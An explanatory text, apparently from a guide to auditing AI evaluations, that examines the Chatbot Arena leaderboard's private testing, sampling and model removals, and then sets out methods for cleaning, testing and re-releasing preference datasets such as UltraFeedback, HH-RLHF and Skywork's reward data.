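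Cohere also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that it had considered about equally good. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. The gap may be partly luck and partly a real difference in how much voters liked them, and one pair of scores isn't enough to tell how much is due to each.

The operator also argues that the effect of luck fades as new votes arrive after release. This is true, but it takes time if the old votes still count. If a score is 14 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 unbiased votes will reduce the error to about 7 points.

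### How often each model appears

A model's sampling rate is the share of battles it takes part in. The researchers recorded the highest daily rate for any model from each provider. This was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI and 18% for Meta, but only about 3% for the nonprofit Ai2 and the startup Reka.

These peaks exaggerate the usual differences. OpenAI's 34% came from 100 battles on a single day, just after it released GPT-4.5, and has a margin of error of about 9 points. Companies with many models also have more opportunities to record an unusually high rate, which is the same selection effect as in private testing. Still, the gap between 34% and 3% is too large to be due to chance.

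The operator said it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors. The audit's figures partly support this, since not every model from a large company appeared often. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then almost a year old, peaked at 1.7%, below either company's highest rate.

Appearing in more battles makes a model's score more precise but doesn't directly raise it. Arena also reweights the battles when it calculates scores, so that the choice of pairings doesn't bias the results. Reweighting can't correct for a company's choice of which variant to publish, because the discarded variants' scores never reach the leaderboard.

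### Who receives the data

More appearances also give a developer more data. A company that runs its own model for the Arena receives every prompt sent to that model, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the model's data. The researchers estimate from the number of battles each model played that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. There were about 3 million votes, with two answers per battle, so each company's share amounts to more than a million prompts, though many prompts went to both.

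Proprietary models together received 61.4%. Open-weight models, which people can download but use only under certain conditions, received 29.7%, and models with fully open licences received 8.9%. The operator objected that the researchers had undercounted open models, whose true share was 40.9%. The audit's two open categories add up to 38.6%, close to the operator's figure, so the two sides mostly disagree about what counts as open.

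Private testing further increases a company's share of the prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

To estimate how much this data helps a model, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same number of examples but varied how many came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B.

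| Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26 percentage points, more than doubling, and most of the gain came from the first 30%. The abstract reports the full increase as a relative gain of 112%, which sounds larger.

Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an LLM judge, not human votes, so it can't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. The researchers note that ArenaHard's rankings correlate 98.6% with the Arena's. But the correlation may weaken when a developer trains a model on similar prompts, because the model may improve more on the test than with voters.

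The experiment also can't show how much of the gain is specific to the Arena. Ordinary chats from another source, such as WildChat, might have produced some of the same improvement. The researchers interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, with the model learning the Arena's peculiarities instead of improving in general. However, about 1,300 steps of training on chats probably wouldn't improve a model's exam knowledge. Testing the model on everyday conversations from another site would be a better check for overfitting.

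### Repeated prompts

Arena data would be more useful for predicting future battles if visitors kept asking the same questions. The researchers looked for repeated questions in single-turn conversations with Cohere's models from November 2024 to April 2025. Removing duplicates reduced the number of prompts by 20.1% on average, with a peak of 26.5% in March.

Some of this repetition may come from Cohere's own tests. A battle between two Cohere models would put the same prompt in the data twice, and the company was running extra variants in March. This problem affects the comparison between months less. In that comparison, 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again in January with identical wording, or 9% when prompts with very similar embeddings were also counted.

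A company with last month's prompts can therefore anticipate only a small share of next month's, since 91% have no close match. It still has to produce answers that voters prefer. The researchers also list removing duplicate prompts among the Arena's safeguards, so repeated questions may affect the ranking less than these figures suggest.

The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A company with recent data could see this shift and train its model accordingly.

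### Models that stopped appearing

The operator had publicly listed 47 models as removed. The researchers report that it had "silently deprecated" another 205 of the 243 public models by almost never showing them. They counted a model as inactive if it averaged 10 or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025.

The paper's percentages imply that 205 is the total number of inactive models, not the number missing from the list. The table shows the counts calculated from those percentages.

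| Licence | Public models | Inactive, on the list | Inactive, not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 120 | 36 | 60 |
| Open-weight | 82 | 2 | 71 |
| Open-source | 41 | 0 | 36 |
| Total | 243 | 38 | 167 |

The corrected figure of 167 also fits the researchers' statement that 64% of the silent removals were open models, while 205 does not. The problem is still serious, because the operator had listed fewer than one in five of the inactive models. But open and proprietary models differed mainly in how often the operator disclosed their removal, and less in how often they were inactive (88–89% of open models and about 80% of proprietary ones).

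Removing a model can distort the ranking even though its old battles still count. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that each model's strength stays the same, so it can compare two models through opponents they have in common. If visitors later ask different kinds of questions, an inactive model's score reflects only the earlier questions.

The researchers illustrated this by simulating four models and two types of task. One model, D, was weak on the first task but strong on the second. When D stayed in the ranking throughout, it could recover as the second task became more common. When the simulation removed D halfway through, D ended up ranked too low, and the order of the other models also changed. The researchers gave D extreme strengths and weaknesses (it beat one rival 10% of the time on the first task and 80% on the second), so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but doesn't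 measure how large it is on the Arena.

A second simulation concerned gaps in the network of battles. If two groups of models never meet, directly or through other opponents, the formula can't place them on one scale. The researchers warn that removing models could create such gaps but don't show that the Arena has any. An auditor can test for them by drawing each model as a point, linking every pair that has met, and checking whether all the points connect. The auditor should also check that there is no way to split the models into two groups so that one group won every battle against the other, because the formula has no finite solution if such a split exists.

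### The Llama 4 dispute

Earlier in April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had entered the leaderboard in second place. It differed from the version Meta had released for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operator added that Meta's interpretation of the leaderboard's policy did not match what it expected from developers, and promised to add the downloadable version and update its rules.

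The leaderboard scored an experimental version that people could not download, which is a separate problem from choosing the luckiest of several identical models. More votes would have made that version's score more accurate, but the score still would not have applied to the model people could download. Testing 27 variants may have helped Meta find a style that voters liked, but the mismatch would have misled readers even if Meta had tested only one.

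The case also weakens the operator's claim, in its reply to the audit, that it had always published results only for publicly available models. That may have been the rule, but the operator evidently hadn't checked that the ranked and released models were the same.

### The rules in 2026

The operator has adopted some of the audit's five main recommendations, but not the two that would most limit private testing. The table compares the recommendations with Arena's rules as of October 2026.

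| Recommendation | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Required for public models only. Developers receive the results for unreleased models privately and can withdraw a model during testing |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit beyond the site's capacity |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such requirement |
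| Choose the battles that most reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
| List every removed model | A public list covers models retired from battles |

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced the public list in June 2025. It also stated openly that all providers could test several variants.

The clearest response to the Llama 4 dispute is a rule for models listed on the leaderboard before their general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks. If the two models differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. The developer must also keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.

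Arena marks the score of a model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. This addresses the risk that luck in private testing inflates a score, but the rule is less precise than Arena's original proposal. In 2025, Arena planned to require 2,000 new votes when a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The current rule applies no matter how many variants the company tested, but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

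Dropping the earlier votes would remove the luck altogether. Arena has done something similar at least once. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, though the entry doesn't give a reason.

Unreleased models can still take up much of the site's traffic. Every battle must include at least one public model, but only 20% of battles have to be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one. Arena also shares conversations with the companies that test these models, so private testing still gives them extra data.

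The rules on sampling have become less specific. The 30 April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example of an adjustment. The October version mentions only adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and the overall user experience, so an outsider wouldn't learn from it that leading models may appear more often.

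An auditor should save a dated copy of the rules along with the scores, and check the changelog for changes in how Arena collects votes. In May 2026, for example, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. It found that these voters favoured the model on the left, and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat. Arena added corrections for both biases, but scores from before and after the change still reflect different mixes of prompts.

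The changelog doesn't record how many private variants each company tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that companies disclose this number, which would let readers estimate how much luck could have added to a new score. Arena could publish the number beside the score without revealing anything else about the unreleased models.

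## Deciding whether to repair, filter or replace a dataset

One dataset can contain several kinds of fault, and they rarely need the same treatment. UltraFeedback, for instance, has a scoring error, leaked test questions and no safety ratings.

| Remedy | Fault it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a field | a mechanical error with a recoverable true value | UltraFeedback's scores of 1 that became 10 |
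| Drop rows | a defect that no label can fix | HH-RLHF pairs with two identical answers |
| Relabel | a wrong label under a clear criterion | the HH-RLHF pair about making a piñata |
| Reweight | labels that are doubtful but still informative | HelpSteer2 pairs on which annotators disagreed |
| Replace answers | good prompts with two bad answers | much of HH-RLHF's harmlessness data |
| Restrict the use | data that suits one purpose but not another | harmful "chosen" answers, which a reward model can rank but a chatbot shouldn't imitate |
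| Stop using it | faults throughout, or a missing criterion | UltraFeedback as a source of safety labels |

A developer can correct a field without collecting new judgements, but has to know which values are wrong. Dividing every 10 in UltraFeedback by ten would also turn the correct 10s into 1s, so the developer first has to check each one against the critiques or aspect ratings.

Replacing answers can introduce a new shortcut. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a paper on training with faulty labels, uses HH-Golden, a dataset that keeps HH-RLHF's prompts but has better chosen answers. If a stronger model writes all the chosen answers and none of the rejected ones, a reward model may learn to recognize that model's style. The shortcut tests for length and format are therefore worth repeating after answers are replaced.

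### Dropping pairs or reversing their labels

When an LLM judge disagrees with a label, a developer can drop the pair or reverse the label. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 labels were wrong and the judge flagged 270 pairs, 90 of which had wrong labels. Dropping all 270 leaves 730 pairs with 10 wrong labels, an error rate of 1.4%. Reversing them leaves 1,000 pairs with 190 wrong labels, which raises the error rate from 10% to 19%. Reversal reduces errors only if more than half of the flags are right.

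Dropping pairs also discards good data, since 180 of the 270 had correct labels. Human reviewers could identify and keep these, at modest expense for a dataset of this kind. Yeh and Li (2025) estimate in *Clean First, Align Later* that GPT-4o can judge all of HH-RLHF's roughly 160,000 training pairs for about $350. At the five cents per judgement paid to CHH-RLHF's annotators, three human opinions on every pair would cost about $24,000, and reviewing only the flagged pairs would cost much less.

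### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

Reweighting multiplies each pair's loss by a number, so a pair with weight 0.5 affects training half as much. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) compares its own way of choosing the weights with one that needs a small trusted set. To build that set, the researchers took 256 pairs from a dataset of summaries, sampling each topic separately, and reversed a label only if three language models all classified it as wrong.

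Another approach changes the loss for every pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this when a developer knows the share of wrong labels, ε. If L(c, r) is the DPO loss with the label as given and L(r, c) is the loss with the label reversed, the adjusted loss is

L_robust = [(1 − ε) · L(c, r) − ε · L(r, c)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.15, the formula is 1.21 times the ordinary loss minus 0.21 times the reversed one. A label is correct with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε. Averaging the formula over both cases cancels the reversed terms and leaves only the loss for the correct label.

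Training with a loss adjusted for label errors works on average if every label is equally likely to be wrong and the error rate is known. Neither condition holds for HH-RLHF, where GPT-4's verdicts are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 3% to 26%. In Yeh and Li's experiments, models trained with one such loss, rDPO, scored lower than models trained with ordinary DPO on all four uncleaned datasets. They ran each combination only once, so rDPO might do better with other settings, but in these experiments the adjusted loss did not remove the need to inspect the labels.

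### A fair test of cleaning

If a filter removes 30,000 of 100,000 pairs and the trained model improves, the cause may be better labels. It may also be shorter training, since one pass over 70,000 pairs takes 30% fewer steps, which helps if the full run overtrained the model. The filter may also have changed the mix of tasks. Separating these effects requires more than one comparison.

| Training set | Rows | What comparing it with the cleaned set measures |
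|---|---|---|
| Full original | 100,000 | whether the cleaning pays off in practice |
| Random subset | 70,000 | the effect of the filter beyond the change in size |
| Random subset with the cleaned set's mix of tasks, sources and lengths | 70,000 | the effect of the labels beyond the change in content |

Every run should use the same starting model, settings and number of steps. For a relabelled dataset, the control can simply be the same rows with their original labels.

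Each comparison also needs several runs with different random seeds. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across runs that differ only in seed, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.7, so a one-point gain could easily be due to chance. Five runs of each version reduce the standard error to 0.3.

The developer should choose the filter's settings on one set of prompts and report results on another. The final test needs human judgements or reference answers that did not come from the judge used to clean the data. Otherwise, a model may score better just because it has learned to match that judge's ratings.

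### DPO on relabelled HH-RLHF

Liu and colleagues, who made CHH-RLHF, used DPO with the same settings to train two models on the original and cleaned versions of the dataset. Cleaning removed 3,604 of the 76,256 training pairs and apparently reversed the 20,938 labels that GPT-4 disagreed with. The reward model Starling-34B scored the results, and higher (less negative) scores are better.

| Test prompts | Pythia 2.8B, original | Pythia 2.8B, cleaned | LLaMA 7B, original | LLaMA 7B, cleaned |
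|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −10.3 | −9.5 | −9.7 | −8.9 |
| Helpfulness | −10.0 | −9.7 | −9.4 | −9.0 |
| Mixed | −10.1 | −9.4 | −9.3 | −9.0 |

All six scores rose. The cleaned set is only 5% smaller, so its size is unlikely to explain the gains. However, the largest gains were on harmlessness, even though the training set probably contained only helpfulness pairs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra weight GPT-4 gave to harmlessness rather than from correcting mistakes under the original criterion.

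Liu and colleagues chose Starling-34B as the scorer because its scores were reasonably consistent with human ratings, but it was trained on AI feedback, so it may share some of GPT-4's preferences. They report one score for each model on each test set, and no human evaluation of these DPO models.

### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li tested 13 methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2-Preference. For each version of the data, they trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the chosen answers and then applied DPO. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model, URM, gave the trained models' answers. Scores are comparable only within a column.

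| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Drop pairs if most of six reward models contradict the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse those labels instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Drop pairs only if all six contradict the label | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Drop pairs if GPT-4o contradicts the label | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
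| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Dropping pairs by majority vote improved the score on all four datasets, but across all 13 cleaning methods, cleaning lowered the score in 30 of 52 cases. On UltraFeedback, 10 of the 13 methods did worse than no cleaning.

Dropping flagged pairs worked better than reversing their labels in 16 of 20 direct comparisons. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Reversing a label can't fix a poor prompt. Some of the flagged labels were also correct, so reversing them added errors.

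Skywork AI's "40M" reward model also learned from reversed pairs, but it is only weak evidence that reversing pairs helps. Its lead on JudgeBench disappeared when Wang changed the test's format.

Some of Yeh and Li's results are hard to explain by label quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, dropping the pairs whose labels conflict with all six reward models almost halved the score. But dropping every pair whose label conflicts with most of the models, a larger group that includes the first, raised the score by a third. Unstable training may have affected some of the runs.

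The method in the last row doesn't use the labels. On HH-RLHF it discards about 96% of the data, yet the resulting model scored higher than one trained on the full dataset. The selection of complex prompts, the much shorter training, or both may explain the improvement. Training on a random sample of 6,000 prompts would have shown which, but the benchmark has no such control.

The evidence for the majority vote is stronger because Yeh and Li also tested it with other training algorithms and models. It raised the URM score in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. When they tried four other base models, it helped all four on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but only two on UltraFeedback and one on HelpSteer2. Nvidia had already removed the most disputed pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, which may have left less for another filter to fix.

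URM isn't fully independent of the six voting models, although it wasn't one of them. One of the six is Skywork's reward model, and Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI list URM's developers among the researchers who adopted their data. Yeh and Li therefore repeated the scoring with two more reward models. The majority vote still did best in most cases, but one of the two models scored the uncleaned version of UltraFeedback above all 13 cleaned versions.

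They also report how often GPT-4o judged the new model at least as good as the original. This measure counts ties as successes, so two identical models that tie 20% of the time would each score 60% rather than 50%. All 13 methods scored above 50% on UltraFeedback, even though most lowered the reward score.

Yeh and Li recommend removing 20–30% of the pairs. They tested removal rates in detail for two methods on each dataset. The best reward score came from removing 20–30% in only three of the eight cases, and from removing 10%, the smallest amount they tried, in four.

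### Filtering and rebuilding a mixture

Djuhera and colleagues ran a simpler test on five datasets. They dropped every pair in which the reward model FsfairX scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one, then trained a Llama model and a Qwen model with DPO on each version and averaged their scores across 14 benchmarks.

| Dataset | Gain with Llama, points | Gain with Qwen, points |
|---|---|---|
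| TuluDPO | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.46 | 0.65 |
| ORPO | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 0.46 | 0.71 |

Any one of these gains could be luck, but ten out of ten is consistent. Most of the benchmarks have reference answers or run the model's code, so they don't depend on FsfairX's scores. Again, there is no comparison with a random subset of the same size.

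The same filter failed when Djuhera and colleagues used it alone on a mixture of all five datasets. The Llama model averaged 51.7, compared with 54.0 for unfiltered TuluDPO, and its MATH score fell from 22.7 to 13.8. A filter that only checks labels does nothing to preserve a good balance of tasks.

The final mixture, UltraMix, combines filters for label agreement, prompt quality and task. It has 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO, but all eight models tested scored higher with it, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. About a fifth of UltraMix is credited to the other four datasets, so this result tests curation more broadly, not only cleaning. Leaked questions may also account for a little of the gain, because UltraFeedback contains the questions from TruthfulQA, one of the 14 benchmarks. Without TruthfulQA, the Llama model's gain falls from 2.1 points to 1.7.

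Models trained on an earlier, stricter version of UltraMix did worse at programming and at following precise instructions. Djuhera and colleagues then added 17,000 pairs, mainly mathematics and code, and another 3,000 with prompts that Llama had rated only "average", after which the losses disappeared. They credit the last 3,000 pairs with an improvement across all tasks, but the mixture's sources changed by more than 3,000 rows between the versions before and after that addition, so other changes may have contributed.

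### Whether errors average out

One argument against cleaning is that a large dataset can tolerate mistakes, which is true if the mistakes are random. Suppose people prefer a certain kind of answer 80% of the time, and 15% of the labels are reversed at random. The labels will then favour that kind of answer 71% of the time. The preference is weaker but not reversed, and more data will make it clearer.

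Now suppose the same number of errors all fall in one kind of pair, which makes up a fifth of the dataset. Three quarters of the labels in that group are wrong, so a model learns to prefer the worse answer for those pairs. Adding more data from the same source reinforces the mistake.

Much of the research on faulty labels tests only random errors. *PLC-DPO* reverses up to 30% of labels at random, and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* also uses random swaps. Both compare methods fairly by giving each one the same corrupted data, but a method that handles random errors may still fail on a shared bias. The stated rates also leave out errors already in the dataset. If 10% of the original labels are wrong, reversing 20% of all labels at random makes 26% wrong.

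In the earlier formatting experiments, a few one-sided pairs were enough to make a reward model favour bold text, so even a little systematic bias can affect training. Comparing Notus with Zephyr is less useful here because Argilla changed more than the faulty scores.

Critics of filtering also worry that it removes hard cases, in which the label is right and the reward model is wrong. Djuhera and colleagues found some support for this concern in HelpSteer3. Keeping only the pairs with the largest score differences lowered the benchmark average by 1.1 points with Llama and 0.7 with Qwen, while dropping only the pairs with contradicted labels raised it by 0.7 and 0.4. Pairs with close scores seem worth keeping if their labels are right, although the first filter also removed more data.

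Some developers deliberately drop easy cases instead. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI kept WildGuardMix's adversarial pairs but left out its ordinary safety pairs, because an early version of their reward model already judged most of those correctly. *Human-AI Curation Synergy* describes how Skywork selected 26 million of 40 million pairs for its newer collection. People verified some labels, and language models used those labels to guide the selection. The paper attributes the results to both this curation and the amount of data. With human verification, such a process may keep a hard pair that an automatic vote would discard.

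The comparisons are least informative about minority views. Yeh and Li warn that automatic cleaning may remove these views, but an average reward score can't detect the loss, and may rise if the scorer favors responses the majority prefers. To check for this loss, a developer could compare removal rates across groups of annotators, then test the trained models on held-out labels from each group. Both steps require knowing who gave each label. PRISM links ratings to individual people, but HH-RLHF's released pairs don't include this information.

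## Releasing a corrected dataset

A developer who has repaired a dataset still has to publish it in a way that lets people tell the new version from the old one. Otherwise, the repair just adds another collection with a familiar name. A good re-release includes:

1. a new version number, with the old version keeping its own
2. a list of the changed rows, with identifiers that work in both versions
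3. the reason for each kind of change
4. the script that made the changes
5. a warning on the old version's page, with a link to the new one
6. a message to people who trained models on the old version or built other datasets from it

If rows were removed because they contain personal details, publishing them would expose those details again. The list of removed rows should therefore contain only identifiers, and the old version of the dataset should come down.

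Correcting a dataset can also change who may use it. In their HelpSteer3-Preference paper, Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's terms can limit commercial use of data labelled by GPT-4. HH-RLHF's licence allows commercial use, so a developer who relabels it with GPT-4 may produce a version that some companies can't use. The release notes should mention this possible restriction.

### The UltraFeedback versions

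UltraFeedback had two separate faults, the false overall scores and the TruthfulQA questions, and different groups fixed them in different copies.

| Version | How it picks the chosen answer | TruthfulQA questions | False top scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 63,967 prompts | leaves this to the user | included | included |
| Hugging Face's binarized version, as used for Zephyr | highest overall score | included | included |
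| Allen Institute for AI's cleaned version | probably highest overall score | removed | probably included |
| Argilla's first version, about 63,600 rows | highest average rating | included | not used |
| Argilla's cleaned version, about 60,900 rows | highest average rating | removed | not used |

The "probably" entries are inferred from the name of the Allen Institute's copy, which adds "cleaned" to the name of Hugging Face's version. When YodelJudo asked the makers of StableLM Zephyr about the leak, he also asked whether they would train a second version on clean data, and suggested the Allen Institute's and Argilla's copies. Using either would remove the TruthfulQA questions. But if the inference is right, the two copies mark different answers as best for roughly half of the prompts, and only Argilla's avoids the scoring error.

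Argilla's cleaned version has about 2,700 fewer rows than its first, but TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so something else must explain most of the difference. Argilla may have removed other rows. The smaller count comes from a later study by Ivison and colleagues, so they may instead have filtered the data themselves. A list of removed rows would show which explanation is right.

Argilla also made an expanded version of the cleaned data. It pairs the chosen answer with every other answer to the prompt, rather than with one picked at random. So two developers who use it will get the same pairs, but a prompt can count up to three times in training.

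Argilla did well to explain the fault, describe its new rule and report how many chosen answers had changed. According to Argilla's model card for Notus, Hugging Face's H4 team also ran an experiment to check the new labels. The main weakness was the name of the first new version, "ultrafeedback-binarized-preferences", which describes the format but doesn't show that the version avoids a known error. A developer choosing between datasets by name could easily pick the faulty one.

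### Skywork's version 0.2

Skywork AI came closer to completing the list. Liu and colleagues were still preparing their paper when the RewardBench team told them about the overlap, and they released version 0.2 with an explanation. Skywork reports on the page for one of the retrained models that it removed 4,957 pairs, all from Magpie Ultra. These made up 18% of Magpie Ultra and 6% of the whole collection, and removing them left 77,016 pairs.

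These figures agree with the results of the search. The script matched 5,402 training prompts in version 0.1 and 445 in version 0.2, a difference of 4,957. Anyone who downloads both versions can repeat this check, which takes minutes and would reveal any change missing from the notes.

The same page links to the removed pairs and to Lambert's explanation, which includes the script. It also "strongly" recommends version 0.2 of both the data and the models to anyone who plans to test on RewardBench. This warning is clear, but it is on a new model's page, so someone who follows an old link straight to the version 0.1 data won't see it. The old page needs its own warning.

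According to *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, the collection was originally called Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, and Skywork AI added "v0.1" only after it had released version 0.2. A paper from September 2024 that gives no version number must therefore refer to the version with the leak, while a later paper could refer to either. Both names contain "80K", although v0.1 has 81,973 pairs and v0.2 has 77,016.

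Lambert, posting as natolambert, released a third version without matches from any source, whereas Skywork AI removed only those in Magpie Ultra. Subtracting all 5,402 matches from 81,973 pairs gives 76,571. But Lambert's script builds the cleaned copy from a list of six sources, while Skywork's paper lists a seventh, Magpie Air, which has 42 pairs. Unless the data file labels those pairs with another source's name, the script drops them without reporting it. Losing 42 pairs would hardly affect a trained model, but an auditor comparing row counts could spend hours looking for the cause.

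Lambert's list of overlapping prompts is also harder to use than it looks. It includes only the closest match in each source for each RewardBench prompt, so it has 673 entries, while the script flagged 5,402 training rows. Its row numbers restart for each source, so row 1,078 on the list isn't necessarily row 1,078 in the full file. To find a removed row, a reader has to search for its text or use Skywork AI's longer list. Giving every row a permanent identifier, such as a checksum of its text, would avoid both problems.

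Skywork AI states that it only took subsets of its source datasets and made no other changes. This makes rows easier to trace, but also means later corrections aren't added automatically. If Nvidia corrected a label in HelpSteer2, Skywork's copy would keep the old one until somebody updated it. Developers of merged datasets should record the version of every source and check the sources for corrections before each release.

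After releasing their models, Liu and colleagues refined the data further, using manual checks and several language models. A subset of 66,000 pairs raised the larger model's RewardBench score from 93.8 to 96.3, and another 20,000 pairs raised it to 96.8. They did not release these models because they couldn't tell whether the scores came from better rewards or from overfitting to the benchmark. This was sensible, since the gain was several times larger than the half-point change from removing the leak. A list of the selected pairs would let other researchers test both explanations.

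### Reaching people who used the old version

Correcting a dataset doesn't correct the models already trained on it or the scores in published papers. Argilla, which built Notus, handled the TruthfulQA leak differently from the team behind Tülu 2. It kept the affected scores in its results, with a warning, credited researchers at the Allen Institute with finding the problem, and promised to remove the questions from future releases. But the scores still count towards the averages in its table, so a reader who skips the warning will compare models on two unreliable numbers, the TruthfulQA score and the average.

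Ivison and colleagues left out the affected scores but kept TruthfulQA in a comparison of earlier training stages, which didn't use UltraFeedback, so their paper gives two averages for the same model. Before preference training, the largest Tülu 2 model averages 73.8 without TruthfulQA and 72.4 with it. The smaller models also score slightly higher without it. Leaving out an unreliable score is safer only if readers can see which tests each average covers.

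Lambert, one of RewardBench's maintainers, added a flag to the leaderboard for models he knew had been trained on Skywork's collection. Liu and colleagues cite four papers by other researchers who had adopted the collection by October 2024, so the overlap could affect models from several groups. The flag gave public notice of the overlap even if a developer had missed the original announcement. It should indicate only that the training data overlapped with the test, not that the overlap inflated scores, because Skywork's own scores rose after the cleanup.

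The flag also depends on developers saying what they trained on. Hugging Face's model pages have a field for this, and the page for Skywork's retrained model lists version 0.2 there. A dataset's maintainer can use this field to find affected models and write to their developers. That is more reliable than waiting for a user to notice, as happened with StableLM Zephyr.

### Old versions that stay in use

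People keep using a dataset after a better version appears. One listing from 2025 or later gives 5,121 downloads for the original UltraFeedback by Cui and colleagues. Argilla's first version, which still contains the TruthfulQA questions, had 312 in an undated count. These numbers are weak evidence, because an automated test can download a dataset repeatedly without anybody training on it. They also don't show why people chose the original. Some may have needed it to build new pairs, because it contains all four answers and their ratings.

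Published experiments are better evidence. Djuhera and colleagues included UltraFeedback in their 2025 comparison and used TruthfulQA as one of their 14 benchmarks, almost two years after the leak became public. They also drew on UltraFeedback for UltraMix, so the leak could affect that newer dataset too, and a warning on UltraFeedback's page would not reach most people who download UltraMix.

Using an old version is sometimes reasonable. Someone who wants to reproduce Zephyr needs the faulty scores, and the TruthfulQA questions do no harm if nobody tests the model on TruthfulQA. So the old version should usually stay available with a warning. But a paper should name the exact version it used and explain the choice, especially if a corrected one existed at the time.

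### Which changes the audits caused

Argilla credits the people who reported the problem that led it to remove the TruthfulQA questions, and Skywork does the same for version 0.2. Other improvements came after an audit but have no stated connection to it.

One example is the Allen Institute's stricter search for test questions. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe "aggressively" removing benchmark questions from their training data, and they released the software they used. They made development decisions using one group of tests, including TruthfulQA and MMLU, and kept another, including the harder MMLU-Pro, for a final check. Lambert and Ivison worked on both Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, so their experience with UltraFeedback may well have influenced these steps, but the paper's overview presents them as part of a general effort to test models carefully.

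Two of the preference datasets released with Tülu 3 have "ultrafeedback" in their names. Judging by the rest of the names, one takes its prompts from WildChat and the other from Tülu 3's earlier training data. A fault in the original UltraFeedback prompts wouldn't necessarily affect either dataset, so an auditor shouldn't treat the shared name as evidence of shared rows.

Nvidia's HelpSteer releases have also become easier to audit. HelpSteer2 let researchers study individual annotators' ratings. HelpSteer2-Preference added written reasons, and for HelpSteer3-Preference each annotator justified each choice in 10 to 50 words. An auditor can compare these reasons with the labels, much as Argilla compared UltraFeedback's scores with GPT-4's critiques.

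Nvidia introduced the written reasons to make its data easier to interpret, and doesn't attribute the change to an outside audit. Wang and colleagues do give the low quality of HH-RLHF as a reason for stricter collection methods, but one of the two papers they cite for this is Nvidia's own report on HelpSteer2. They also stopped using RewardBench to evaluate their reward models because the best models already scored above 95% and the test contained shortcuts, not because of Skywork's leak. In the test's mathematics questions, for example, the correct answers put the result in a box, while the wrong ones put it after "# Answer".

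Nvidia's public dataset still omits some records. Wang and colleagues removed every HelpSteer3 sample for which even one annotator had judged neither answer valid. This probably makes the data better for training, but an auditor can't tell from the remaining rows how often neither answer was valid. Publishing the number of samples removed under each rule would help, even if the samples had to stay private.

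Row counts need the same explanation. The HelpSteer3 paper gives the size of HelpSteer2-Preference as 9,125 samples, while Nvidia had earlier reported 7,118 pairs, a count that leaves out ties. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who saw only the totals might think that Nvidia had added about 2,000 comparisons.

The Arena's operators have also changed what they publish. They released conversations with votes in 2023 and 2025, and a much larger log of battles without text in 2024. In April 2025 they released a smaller set of Llama 4 Maverick's battles, the only release that was clearly a response to outside criticism. That June they introduced a public list of retired models, two months after *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended one.

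### When the data stays private

Skywork AI released the data for its first reward models but not for the second series. In July 2025 it had no plans to release the second set, according to *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. This makes its newer work much harder to check. Lambert needed only a public dataset and a short script to find the overlap in version 0.1, and Skywork AI released a correction within about a month of the original. For the second series, outsiders can't search the prompts, relabel a sample or test whether length predicts the labels. They can only examine the finished models, as Zhilin Wang did by changing the format of JudgeBench.

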